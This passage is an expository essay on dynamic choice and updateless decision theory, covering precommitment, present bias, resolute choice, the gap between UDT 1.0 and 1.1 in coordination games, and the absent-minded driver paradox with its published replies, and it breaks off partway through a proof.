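Once the public has formed its expectations, *e* is fixed, and the government's payoff is highest at *x* = 1 whatever *e* is. A public that understands this expects 1% inflation. The government then chooses 1%, which surprises nobody, and its payoff is −½. If it could keep inflation at zero and the public could rely on that, its payoff would be 0. But if the public expected zero, the government would be tempted to inflate to 1%, which would yield +½.

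The sophisticated policy is therefore 1% inflation, although the best policy is zero. An updateless government would keep inflation at zero if the public's expectations track its real policy. A government that cannot trust itself to do so can precommit by giving the decision to an independent central bank.

### When the utility function changes

A student can do a piece of work tomorrow. The effort costs 1 unit of utility tomorrow and yields 1.5 the day after. She has a present bias: on any given day she counts that day's payoffs in full and every later payoff at half its value. Today she values the plan at

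$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5)=+0.25,$$

so she intends to do the work. Tomorrow the cost will be immediate, and she will value the same work at

$$-1+\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5)=-0.25.$$

If she is naive, she plans to work and then doesn't. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and looks for a penalty. A fine of 0.3, due at once if she skips the work, would be enough, because tomorrow she would rather lose 0.25 than 0.3. She would then do the work and never pay the fine. If she is resolute, she does the work without a fine.

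Strotz found that the only discounting that avoids such reversals gives a payoff *d* days away a weight of *k*<sup>*d*</sup> for some constant *k*, so that each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. With *k* = 0.8, the work is worth −0.8 + 0.96 = +0.16 judged today and −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 judged tomorrow, so the student would keep to the plan. The student's actual weights are 1, ½, ½, and the whole drop comes between today and tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often discount in a way that produces reversals, preferring a larger, later reward until a smaller one is close at hand.

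The conflict comes from weights that depend on a date's distance from the present. Strotz contrasts two reasons for giving special weight to drinking champagne on 26 September. If he does so because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the date approaches and causes no conflict. A weight based on how far away the date is changes every day.

Updatelessness alone does not help the student. She learns nothing between today and tomorrow, so she has no observation to ignore. Under the updateless rule, each self maximises expected utility under the prior, but tomorrow's self need not use today's utility function. With her own function and the same probabilities, tomorrow's self still values the work at −0.25. She would do the work if she adopted today's function, but so would an updateful agent who adopted it.

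The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* introduces the theory as a way to achieve dynamic consistency and opens with the example of hyperbolic discounting, a gradual form of present bias. Under the definition used here, dynamic consistency in that example requires a fixed utility function as well as a fixed prior.

### Does the earlier plan have any authority?

In town, the motorist can ask why a resolution she made in the desert should still matter. Strotz took the same side, holding that it is not rational to keep following a plan merely because it was once the best one. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls an estate until he dies at the end of the year, when control passes to the next. Each brother has his own favourites, and it is hard to see why a later brother should defer to those of an earlier one.

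Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written against resolute choice, follows John Broome in objecting more generally that an agent should not be concerned with an option that is no longer open. The motorist can no longer be left in the desert, so her only remaining choice is whether to have 100 more or 100 less.

Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denied that this always makes it rational to act on it. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treats this objection as a threat to the core of David Gauthier's theory. In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. He was right to take the drug, but that does not make what he does under its influence rational.

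Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies with a case adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crop ripens first, and he is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. His neighbour can tell whether an assurance is sincere. If the farmer judges acts one at a time, he knows he will have sufficient reason not to help, so he cannot sincerely promise to help, and he harvests alone.

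Gauthier concludes that reasons attach to whole courses of action. The farmer cannot choose "assure sincerely and then break my word" as a single course, because choosing to give a sincere assurance includes intending to honour it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and that is his reason to help. Gauthier argues that if this reason were going to weaken by the time the farmer had to act, the farmer could foresee it, and foreseeing it would make the promise impossible.

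This argument shows that the farmer must believe he will help. It less clearly gives him a reason to do so once he has been helped, since he could then conclude that his earlier belief was useful but mistaken. Gauthier admits that, because an agent deliberates from changing positions in time, no connection between aims and reasons can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will make one's life go best.

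According to Piper, McClennen requires that the agent be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. He does not rest the plan's authority on the past self. Planning coordinates her selves and saves resources that matter to her at both times, such as the 50 that the sophisticated motorist would spend on a contract.

Suppose instead that the student can do the same kind of work every day. Judged from today, today's work is worth −0.25 to her and each later day's work is worth +0.25. If her later selves will work only if she works today, she gains by working today as long as at least two more days follow. Her present self then has its own reason to keep to the plan. She loses that reason if her later selves would behave the same way whatever she did, or if this is the last occasion, as with the motorist's debt to a stranger she will never meet again.

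In Michael Bratman's defence of planning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a rational planner should consider how she will regard her choice at the end of the plan, and should usually avoid changes she will regret. The student will regret having skipped the work, so this test supports her plan. The motorist, once safely in town, would not regret keeping her money, so the test gives her no reason to pay. Bratman's test therefore helps with present bias but not with the hitchhiker, which is the reverse of what updatelessness does.

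Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates a drawback of full resoluteness. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and whether you are paid is settled before you are due to drink it. Gauthier and McClennen hold that drinking is rational if you did well to adopt the plan. Many philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable, although they agree that a rational person should resist ordinary temptation.

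Schmied's recent proposal, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, would let both sides keep their intuitions by treating updateless verdicts as cooperation with one's past self. It separates the theory of rational choice from the theory of which commitments to make. On this view, an agent should commit now, in general terms, to doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. In town, such an agent pays because she has bound herself, though she can admit that keeping the money would be the rational act considered on its own. Schmied claims that this gives the same practical recommendations as the updateless theories. He does not prefer the framing, but he thinks it makes those recommendations easier to accept.

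The recasting means accepting Parfit's point, which Gauthier was trying to deny, that a good commitment can require an irrational act. It also depends on the agent being able to bind herself merely by deciding to, and Schmied regards the limits of that ability in people as an empirical question. A commitment can also come too late, as it did for the CDT agent who became updateless only after the prediction. Schmied answers that almost nobody has faced a predictor able to tell, before they committed, exactly what kind of commitment they would make.

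## Why can separate good choices add up to a bad policy?

The motorist's selves disagreed because they used different probabilities, and the student's because they had different utility functions. An updateless agent with a fixed utility function has neither problem, since all its selves use the same prior and want the same outcome. It can still end up with a poor policy if each self chooses its action separately, which Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory allows.

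After an observation *o*, UDT 1.0 picks the action *a* with the highest E[*u* | π(*o*) = *a*] under the prior. UDT 1.1 uses the same prior but first chooses a complete policy,

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\,E[\,u\mid \pi=p\,],$$

where *p* ranges over all policies, and then performs the action π\*(*o*). UDT 1.0 supposes only one response and leaves the rest of the policy open, so it needs some expectation of what the agent would do elsewhere. With two decision points, *o* and *o*′, the value it gives to action *a* is

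$$\sum_{b}P(\pi(o')=b\mid \pi(o)=a)\;E[\,u\mid \pi(o)=a,\;\pi(o')=b\,].$$

The probabilities in this sum are the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour, and a bad policy can enter through them.

Dai reported the flaw in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He had often described his theory as finding the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, but his definition only required it to find the best output for the input it had received. He had assumed that choosing outputs this way would produce the best mapping, because the theory takes account of logical correlations between instances of the same agent. Then he found an apparent counterexample, in which two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose A or B without communicating, and win money only if their choices differ. Even if copy 1 knows that they reason alike, it can't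 infer whether copy 2 would choose A or B if copy 1 chose A. UDT 1.1 can compare whole policies, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2". The reverse policy is equally good, so the copies also need to break ties in the same way.

### The red and green buttons

Demski and colleagues illustrate the flaw with an example that has no tie. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these rules throughout.

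| | Second self presses green | Second self presses red |
|---|---|---|
| First self presses green | $10 | $0 |
| First self presses red | $0 | $5 |

The best policy is to press green twice, and neither self can gain by departing from it alone. The same is true of pressing red twice, because a self that switched to green alone would get nothing instead of $5. Both policies are therefore Nash equilibria between the two selves. In a third equilibrium, each self independently presses green with probability ⅓. This is worth about $3.33, less than either of the others.

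Suppose each self believes that the other will press green with probability *q*, whatever it does. Pressing green is then worth $10*q* in expectation and pressing red $5(1 − *q*), so red is better whenever *q* is below ⅓. If the agent's prior puts *q* that low, UDT 1.0 presses red both times and collects $5. Each self is correct that the other will probably press red, and pressing red is its best reply.

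The selves can also fail to coordinate. Suppose the prior gives the first self a 50% chance of pressing green and the second self a 20% chance. The first self expects the second to press red, so it presses red. The second self thinks the first is likely enough to press green that it presses green, and the agent gets nothing.

UDT 1.0 can still reach the better outcome if the two selves' choices are correlated. Let *g* be the probability that the other self presses green if this one does, and *r* the probability that the other presses red if this one does. Green is worth 10*g* and red is worth 5*r*, so green is better whenever *g* is above ½, even if *r* is 1. An agent that is sure its two selves will match therefore presses green, but UDT 1.0 doesn't require it to be sure of that.

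The example depends on the experimenter's remark about the second time. If the two occasions looked the same to the agent, they would be one decision point with a single response. Green would then be worth $10 and red $5, and UDT 1.0 would press green every time, as Demski and colleagues note. So the agent can lose $5 by learning which occasion it is on.

The same problem can arise without memory loss. In an example from the reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. He also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.0 may take the $10, while UDT 1.1 always takes the $20. If the agent treats its two responses as independent, $20 is again the better choice only when the agent thinks the probability that it would also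 choose $20 on the other result is above ⅓. Updating on the coin wouldn't help, because after seeing heads the agent would still have to guess what it would have chosen on tails.

The commuter could choose separately for each forecast because the benefit of carrying her umbrella after a wet forecast did not depend on what she would do after a fine one. Here, switching the first press from red to green gains $10 if the second press is green and loses $5 if it is red. When the other choices determine whether a change helps or hurts, selves that maximise separately can get stuck with a policy that they could improve only by changing several choices together.

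### Where the agent's expectations come from

In McAllister's formal statement of the theory, a function called the "mathematical intuition" supplies the probabilities. For UDT 1.0, it takes an input and a possible output, and returns the probability of each course of events if the algorithm were to give that output. The formalism doesn't specify how the function computes these probabilities.

This leaves a lot of freedom. In Dai's game, a builder could give a UDT 1.0 agent an intuition which implies that copy 1 wins by choosing A and loses by choosing B, and that copy 2 wins with B and loses with A. The copies would then win, but only because the builder had put the solution into the intuition. A builder could also supply an intuition on which green always yields nothing and red always yields $5. Both selves would then press red, and nothing that happened would contradict the intuition,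 because the agent would never find out what green yields.

In UDT 1.1, the intuition takes a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. That mapping fixes both presses, so the payoff follows from the rules of the game and the agent doesn't have to guess anything about itself.

The drawback of UDT 1.1 is the number of policies it has to compare. With 20 decision points and two actions at each, there are 2<sup>20</sup> policies, more than a million, while UDT 1.0 evaluates only 40 actions. Demski and colleagues think a powerful agent can't feasibly select all its responses in one big computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation. They find UDT 1.0 more promising in this respect and state a condition, Policy Coordination, under which its separate choices don't add up to a bad policy. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own,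 then each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own action at the same decision point. An agent that presses red because *q* is below ⅓ violates this condition, since pressing green twice is better overall but green looks worse on each occasion.

### Following the best joint policy alone

In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, LessWrong contributor Vladimir Slepnev argues that if all players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives everyone the highest possible expected utility. The reason is the same as for the selves of a single agent. The argument covers the absentminded driver, Dai's numbered copies and the people who share a bank account, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players rank the outcomes differently.

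Slepnev draws a practical rule from this for games with a shared utility function. Each player should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, however their beliefs change during the game. The other players need not be copies of the agent, only sufficiently rational, and they have no incentive to cheat. Under most formulations of UDT, an agent has to work out what would follow if "this algorithm" behaved in a certain way, which may require proving detailed theorems about other people's minds. Slepnev had told people for years that this made UDT unusable in real life.

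Slepnev concludes in his post that a player doesn't need to assume that the others use UDT. One commenter suggested instead that the player is justified in assuming it. The commenter gave the example of Psy-Kosh's original problem, in which "nay" is the best answer if everyone gives it, but one person shouldn't say "nay" if the others have all settled on "yea". Likewise, a self that knows the other has pressed red should press red too. Slepnev accepted the correction but said he kept changing his mind about the whole idea.

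With the correction, the argument depends on what the players can expect of one another. Knowing that a policy is an equilibrium can't settle this, because pressing red twice is also an equilibrium. Abram Demski objected in the comments that players who each rely on a Nash equilibrium may end up in a poor one, as in the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hare, both will, although both would prefer to share a stag.

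Slepnev's rule avoids the hare equilibrium because it specifies which equilibrium each player should follow. He also proposes extending the rule to players with different utility functions if some group of them, like the two hunters, can jointly secure the best possible result for every member. A player who knows nothing special about the others has a fairly good reason to expect them to follow the rule, since the outcome it selects is best for all of them. In the button game, she needs only a little more than a one-in-three chance that the other player will press green to justify pressing it herself. But the equilibrium argument alone doesn't supply this judgement about the other player.

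Philosophers have a related idea, team reasoning, in which a person asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the others will do?" *Guard against temptation* applies it within a single life. A person at one moment can identify with the person who exists over time and reason about what that person should do. In the button game, the "I" question has two self-consistent answers, red and green, but the "we" question has only one. The paper is about willpower, where the judgement of the moment may differ from that of the person over time, so its proposal also covers selves who do not already agree.

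### Selecting an equilibrium or reaching one

Demski saw UDT 1.1 as a way to select the best Nash equilibrium. Slepnev disagreed, arguing that it can reach equilibria that UDT 1.0 cannot. He offered two games to distinguish the two ideas.

In the first, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. The players must select between more than one equilibrium, but Slepnev holds that UDT 1.0 can solve the game. This game is the red and green button game with larger stakes and without the information that distinguished the two selves.

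In the second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't have to choose between equilibria. Slepnev nevertheless claims that UDT 1.0 cannot solve this game and UDT 1.1 can.

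Slepnev's claim depends on the agent reasoning by searching for proofs. When UDT 1.0 receives an observation, it looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive this observation take this action, I get this much". In the first game both players receive the same observation, so it can prove that pressing 2 yields $200. In the second, if the experimenter tells Alice to press 1, she would need to prove something like "if everyone told to press 1 complies, I get $500". But Bob may have been told to press 2, and that condition doesn't determine what he would do then. UDT 1.1 instead considers the policy "press whichever button I am told to press", and the $500 follows directly from the rules.

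Demski couldn't see why the second game should be hard, because he was thinking of an agent that assigns probabilities. If Bob has the same instruction as Alice, he has the same observation and will act as she does, so obeying yields $500 and disobeying yields nothing. If he has the other instruction and obeys with probability *q* whatever she does, obeying is worth

$$500q+100(1-q)=100+400q,$$

and disobeying is worth 100*q*. Alice should obey in either case. Demski's only exception was an agent that takes its own obedience as evidence that the other player will disobey.

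He was more doubtful about the first game. He thought UDT 1.0 would probably solve it, but only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated, and the theory has no mechanism that makes an agent believe in such correlations. If Alice treats Bob's choice as independent of hers, she presses 2 only when she thinks the probability that he will press 2 is above ⅓.

| Decision rule | Matching buttons | Obeying instructions |
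|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.0, reasoning by proof | proves that 2 yields $200 and presses it | finds no useful proof |
| UDT 1.0, reasoning by probability | presses 2 if it expects a match or thinks 2 likely enough | obeys, unless it expects obedience to go with the other player's disobedience |
| UDT 1.1 | presses 2 | obeys |

Which game is harder depends on whether the agent reasons by proof or by probability, and the same difference appears in the red and green button game. A UDT 1.0 agent that relies on proof can't derive a payoff for either colour, because the payoff also depends on its response to a different observation. UDT 1.1 lets that agent reach an equilibrium. An agent that relies on probability can value both colours but may settle on red, so UDT 1.1 helps it by selecting the better equilibrium. The formulas for UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 given above use expected values, so Demski's description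 fits them better in this case. But Slepnev's second game shows that an agent can need help even when there is only one equilibrium. He granted that the distinction might become less clear once agents reason by probability, and thought that only a formal account of mathematical intuition could settle the matter.

### Selves that distrust one another

Threats among an agent's successive selves can keep a bad policy in place. Suppose a writer can spend each day working steadily, which is worth 2 units of utility, overworking, which is worth 1 because it exhausts her, or idling, which is worth 0. She gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before. Strotz found that this kind of discounting causes no preference reversals, so all her selves agree on which future is best. Steady work every day is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and overwork every day is worth 10.

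Her policy is to overwork as long as she has overworked on every earlier day, and to be idle forever once she has done anything else. Steady work would be better on any single day, but she expects her later selves to respond to it with permanent idleness. Steady work today is therefore worth 2 in total, while overworking as usual is worth 10. So she overworks, as does each later self for the same reason. Every self is right about what the later ones would do, and none can gain by deviating alone, so the policy is a multiselves equilibrium, but it is worth half as much as the best one. It remains an equilibrium for any daily discount factor of at least ½.

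The threat of idleness is not credible, like the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game. The morning after a day of steady work, the writer would gain 2 by working steadily again, since under the policy her later selves will be idle anyway, so subgame perfection excludes the policy. UDT 1.0 does not rule out the threat if the prior gives a day of steady work zero probability. What she would do after such a day then makes no difference to expected utility under the prior, so idleness ties with every other response. UDT 1.1 rejects the policy because it compares a whole life of overwork, worth 10, with one of steady work, worth 20.

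## Why does the absent-minded driver seem to want to change a good plan?

The writer's selves followed a bad policy that none of them could improve alone. The absent-minded driver instead starts with the best policy available to him, but once he is on the road, he seems to have a reason to abandon it.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, the driver sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows he will not remember whether he has already passed one. The two exits are therefore a single decision point that can occur twice on one trip, and his policy must be the same at both.

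Without randomising, he can only turn off at every exit, which yields 0, or drive on at every exit, which yields 1. Neither gets him home. If he randomises afresh at each exit and drives on with probability *p*, his expected payoff at the bar is

$$V(p)=(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^{2}\cdot 1=4p-3p^{2}.$$

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, so the best value of *p* is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3. In 900 trips he would turn off at the first exit 300 times, get home 200 times and reach the motel 400 times.

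### What he should believe at an exit

In those 900 trips he comes to an exit 1,500 times, 900 times at the first and 600 at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein set his belief equal to these long-run proportions, so when he finds himself at an exit he gives the first a probability of 900/1,500, or 3/5. In general he makes *p* visits to the second exit for every visit to the first, and the probability that he is at the first is

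$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+p}.$$

Philosophers call this rule thirding, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, since one waking in three follows heads. David Lewis defended one half. *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver* sets out both answers in a common framework and finds that the driver's problem supports Elga's.

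Thirding changes an agent's probabilities even when he has learned nothing. The driver was certain at the bar that he would come to an exit, yet when he does, the same plan looks better to him. The plan is still worth 4/3 if he is at the first exit, but it is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 if he is at the second. Thirding gives these two cases probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, so the plan's expected value is now 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5.

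In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain such shifts with a passenger who has no decision to make about the route. His car turns off at each of two exits with probability 1/2, and he too cannot tell the exits apart. At the start, the chance of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4. When he is at an exit, he assigns a probability of 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, so the chance becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Suppose that at the start and at each exit someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. He expects to lose $5 on a ticket bought at the start and gain about $3.33 on one bought at an exit, so he refuses the first offer and accepts the later ones.

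There is nothing wrong with refusing a ticket at the start and buying one at each exit, and an updateless passenger would do the same. Someone who buys at every exit holds one ticket if the car turns off at the first and two if it goes further. Half the time he loses $30, a quarter of the time he loses $60, and a quarter of the time he gains $140, for an average gain of $5 per trip. The ticket at the first exit is a bad purchase, and the ticket at the second is a better one because he buys it only if the car gets that far.

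So a change in the driver's probabilities doesn't necessarily make him change his plan. Whether he changes it depends on which alternatives he compares once he has the new probabilities.

### If he can change both exits

Suppose the driver arrives at an exit with the plan *p* = 2/3 and the belief α = 3/5, and asks which probability of driving on he should use from here on. If he is at the first exit, a new plan is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. He therefore maximises

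$$\alpha(4p-3p^{2})+(1-\alpha)(4-3p),$$

and the best choice is *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), as long as that is not negative. With α = 3/5, this gives *p* = 1/3. He now wants to turn off twice as often as he had planned, and he expects the change to raise his payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that he would keep to his original plan only if he were certain of being at the first exit, a belief they consider unreasonable.

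If he made this change on every trip, he would do worse. With *p* = 1/3, in 900 trips he turns off at the first exit 600 times, gets home 200 times and reaches the motel 100 times. He gets home as often as before, but he spends 300 more nights in the disastrous area instead of the motel, and his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. The new plan seems better because he keeps a weight of 2/5 on the second exit while he compares plans, even though he would have reached that exit only half as often if he had followed the new plan from the start.

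The new plan isn't stable either. Once he is used to driving on with probability 1/3, his belief that he is at the first exit rises to 3/4, and the formula gives 1/2. Substituting α = 1/(1 + *p*) into the formula shows that a driver used to *p* wants to switch to 2/3 − *p*/2. Starting from 2/3, his plans go to 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and 11/24, and converge on 4/9. At *p* = 4/9 the formula gives back the same plan, so he has no wish to change. This is the only plan that Piccione and Rubinstein's definition of time consistency allows, and it means turning off with probability 5/9. Its value at the bar is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the best plan's.

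Dong describes the difficulty as a circle in which the strategy determines the belief and the belief then determines the strategy. One might hope to escape it by recalculating the belief for every plan under consideration. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* tried this. The quantity to maximise becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about *p* = 0.53, and that plan is worth about 1.28 at the bar. The commenter also found the reason it falls short of 4/3. A trip that passes through both exits enters the calculation twice, although it pays only once. (A driver who instead gives each trip the same total weight, as in the rule called double halving, gets 2/3 again.)

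### If he can change only what he does now

Aumann, Hart and Perry reject the comparison that leads to 1/3 in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, they argue that the driver knows he will reach the same conclusion at both exits, but can determine his action only at the exit where he is. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask whether to turn off or drive on now.

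Suppose his plan is to drive on with probability *p*, and his belief fits that plan. Turning off now is worth nothing at the first exit and 4 at the second. Driving on now is worth 4 − 3*p* at the first exit, because he will follow the plan at the next one, and 1 at the second. The two expected payoffs are

$$\text{turn off: }\frac{4p}{1+p},\qquad \text{drive on: }\frac{(4-3p)+p}{1+p}=\frac{4-2p}{1+p}.$$

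Turning off and driving on are equally good only when *p* = 2/3, where each is worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made at the bar. If *p* were lower he would rather drive on, and if it were higher he would rather turn off, so no other plan passes the test. Piccione and Rubinstein described the same test in their original paper as the "modified" multiselves approach, with the driver's "twin-self" in charge of the other exit, and proved that an optimal strategy passes it in general.

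Thirding agrees with the plan made at the bar because the advantage of driving on over turning off is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), and 4 − 6*p* is the slope of *V*. A small increase in *p* affects both exits, and its total effect on a trip is the sum of its effects at each exit, weighted by how often he reaches that exit. Thirding uses the same weights, divided by the expected number of visits.

| What the driver takes himself to control at an exit | His belief about where he is | Probability of driving on | Value at the bar |
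|---|---|---|---|
| both exits | fixed at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| both exits | must fit the plan he settles on | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| both exits | recalculated for each plan he compares | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| the present exit only | must fit the plan he settles on | 2/3 | 1.33 |

This solution needs a randomising device. If the driver can only plan to turn off at every exit or drive on at every exit, he seems to have a reason to depart from either plan. If he plans always to drive on, he assigns probability ½ to being at each exit, so turning off now seems to be worth 2, against 1 for driving on. If he plans always to turn off, he knows he is at the first exit, where driving on would take him to the second and so home, for a payoff of 4. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, and they see no reason why a definition of rational behaviour should require the agent to have a randomising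 device.

An updateless driver follows the plan with the highest expected value at the bar, which is to drive on with probability 2/3 if he can randomise and always drive on if he can't. Dai asks why Aumann and his co-authors didn't recommend remembering or recomputing the best plan at each exit. Their test is more complicated, and in other problems several plans can pass it when only one is best. Dai concedes that the updateless answer makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit, which he finds unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should think.

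### The debate over the paradox

*Games and Economic Behavior* published the original paper in 1997 together with several replies, which differ on whether the driver faces a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein base their case for a paradox on two principles. Someone who has chosen an optimal plan shouldn't need to check it again unless his information or preferences change. He should also maximise his expected payoff, given his beliefs, whenever he acts. These principles conflict for the driver even though neither his preferences nor his information has changed in a way he didn't foresee.

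Aumann and colleagues deny any paradox or inconsistency, although they accept that the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) concludes similarly, by a different argument, that the driver's evaluation of his plan does change over time, from 4/3 to 8/5 in the numbers above, but that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning it.

Gilboa (1997) argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that a decision problem can and should be formulated so that no decision point occurs twice on one path, and that doing so removes the paradox. In his version the driver consists of two agents, each equally likely to act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both drive on with probability *p*, a given agent acts at the first exit with probability ½ and at the second with probability ½*p*, the same ratio that thirding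 gives. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is *p* = 2/3.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer that nobody would see the situation as two agents of this kind. The two-agent game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always turns off and the other always drives on. It is worth 2, because half the time the agent who drives on comes first and the other then turns off for home. A single driver cannot copy this equilibrium, because he would have to know which of the two agents he was.

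Piccione and Rubinstein report Joseph Halpern's proposal that a driver who reconsiders should assume he is at the first exit, which sets α to 1 and keeps *p* at 2/3. The reasoning may be that if he wants to change the plan now, he would have changed it at any earlier exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should not draw a similar conclusion when he decides to keep the plan, since he may well be at the second exit in that case.

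Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, considers forgetting in general. The commuter who forgets the forecast by noon can't change her noon instruction at breakfast, because at noon she will notice nothing unusual and will follow the original plan. Battigalli therefore lets an agent who reconsiders change only her present act and her acts at decision points that the original plan would never reach. If her plan is optimal, she never has a reason to make any of these changes. The driver always reaches his only decision point, so he can change only his present act.

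Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the restriction suits a team whose members cannot communicate well, but they don't think forgetting always imposes it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, someone may forget a detailed report but remember what she decided to do about it. If the commuter could remember the words "leave it" until noon, she could change the instruction for fine days only. The description of the problem should include such a memory, as Battigalli says it should include any way of influencing one's later beliefs.

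Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, observes that Gilboa makes essentially the same argument as Aumann, Hart and Perry. He objects to the assumption, common in the debate, that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall perceives its situation. He also describes an alternative in which the driver expects the strategy he picks now to govern his later behaviour too, which leads back to turning off with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein side with Lipman. They ask why a driver who will face identical circumstances at the next exit should treat a change now as a one-off with no bearing on what he does later. In their original paper they had called commitment to the best ex ante strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but in their reply they say they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox.

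They also suggest a way to give the driver the disputed control. A program computes his lottery at each exit and then prompts him to type Y or N. If he types Y, the program carries out the lottery; if he types N, he replaces it with a program that drives on with a fixed probability *p*\* at this exit and any later one. If the original lottery is the best ex ante plan and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier exit, N looks better to him for every *p*\* strictly between 0 and 2/3. With *p*\* = 1/3, for instance, he expects a payoff of 1.8 from N and 1.6 from Y, the same values he compared when he took himself to control both exits.

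If he always typed N, he would install the new program at the first exit on every trip and earn 1 on average, while always typing Y earns 4/3. But if he types N at random one time in four, he earns 1.375, more than any plan could earn in the original problem. The installed program works as a small memory. A driver who is asked at the second exit has not installed it yet, so typing N there makes him turn off more often at the exit that leads home. If he knew about the keyboard, he would choose this policy at the bar. Y and N would then be equally good at the exits, since each is worth 5/3. Real control over later exits therefore changes the best plan. The driver in the original story has no keyboard, and when he reasons as if he had one, he gives up a plan worth 4/3 for one worth 1.

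## Is each step of the best policy rational when it is taken?

The driver who believed he controlled only the present exit had no reason to abandon the plan he had made at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that such a driver never has reason to abandon the best policy. In 2016 Jessica Taylor published a proof for a setting that also covers many predictors, in which the agent remembers nothing and sees only its present observation. She showed that every policy that is optimal ex ante is consistent with causal decision theory, provided the agent uses thirding to form beliefs about where it is.

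### Counting visits

A run of the problem passes through a series of states, such as "at the first exit" and "at the second exit". In each state the agent receives an observation, which may be the same in several states. The agent then acts according to its policy π, and the act either leads to another state or ends the run with some utility. The only restriction is that the expected length of a run must be finite.

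The proof uses two quantities. *N*(*s*) is the expected number of visits to state *s* in one run if the agent follows π. For the driver, who drives on with probability *p*, *N* is 1 at the first exit and *p* at the second. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility if the agent is in state *s*, performs act *a* this once, and follows π from then on. For the driver, *Q* is 4 − 3*p* for driving on at the first exit.

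Thirding gives each state that shows observation *o* a probability equal to its share of the expected visits. If *N*(*o*) is the total number of expected visits to those states, the causal value of act *a* after observing *o* is

$$C(o,a)=\sum_{s\text{ shows }o}\frac{N(s)}{N(o)}\,Q(s,a).$$

By the theorem, if π is optimal ex ante, then every act it sometimes performs after an observation with positive probability has the highest causal value available at that point.

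To prove it, suppose the agent shifts a small probability ε from act *b* to act *a* whenever it observes *o*. On each visit to a state that shows *o*, there is now a chance ε that *a* replaces *b*. A replacement in state *s* changes the expected utility by *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*). Two replacements in the same run have a probability of order ε², which is negligible beside ε when ε is small. The change in ex ante value is therefore approximately

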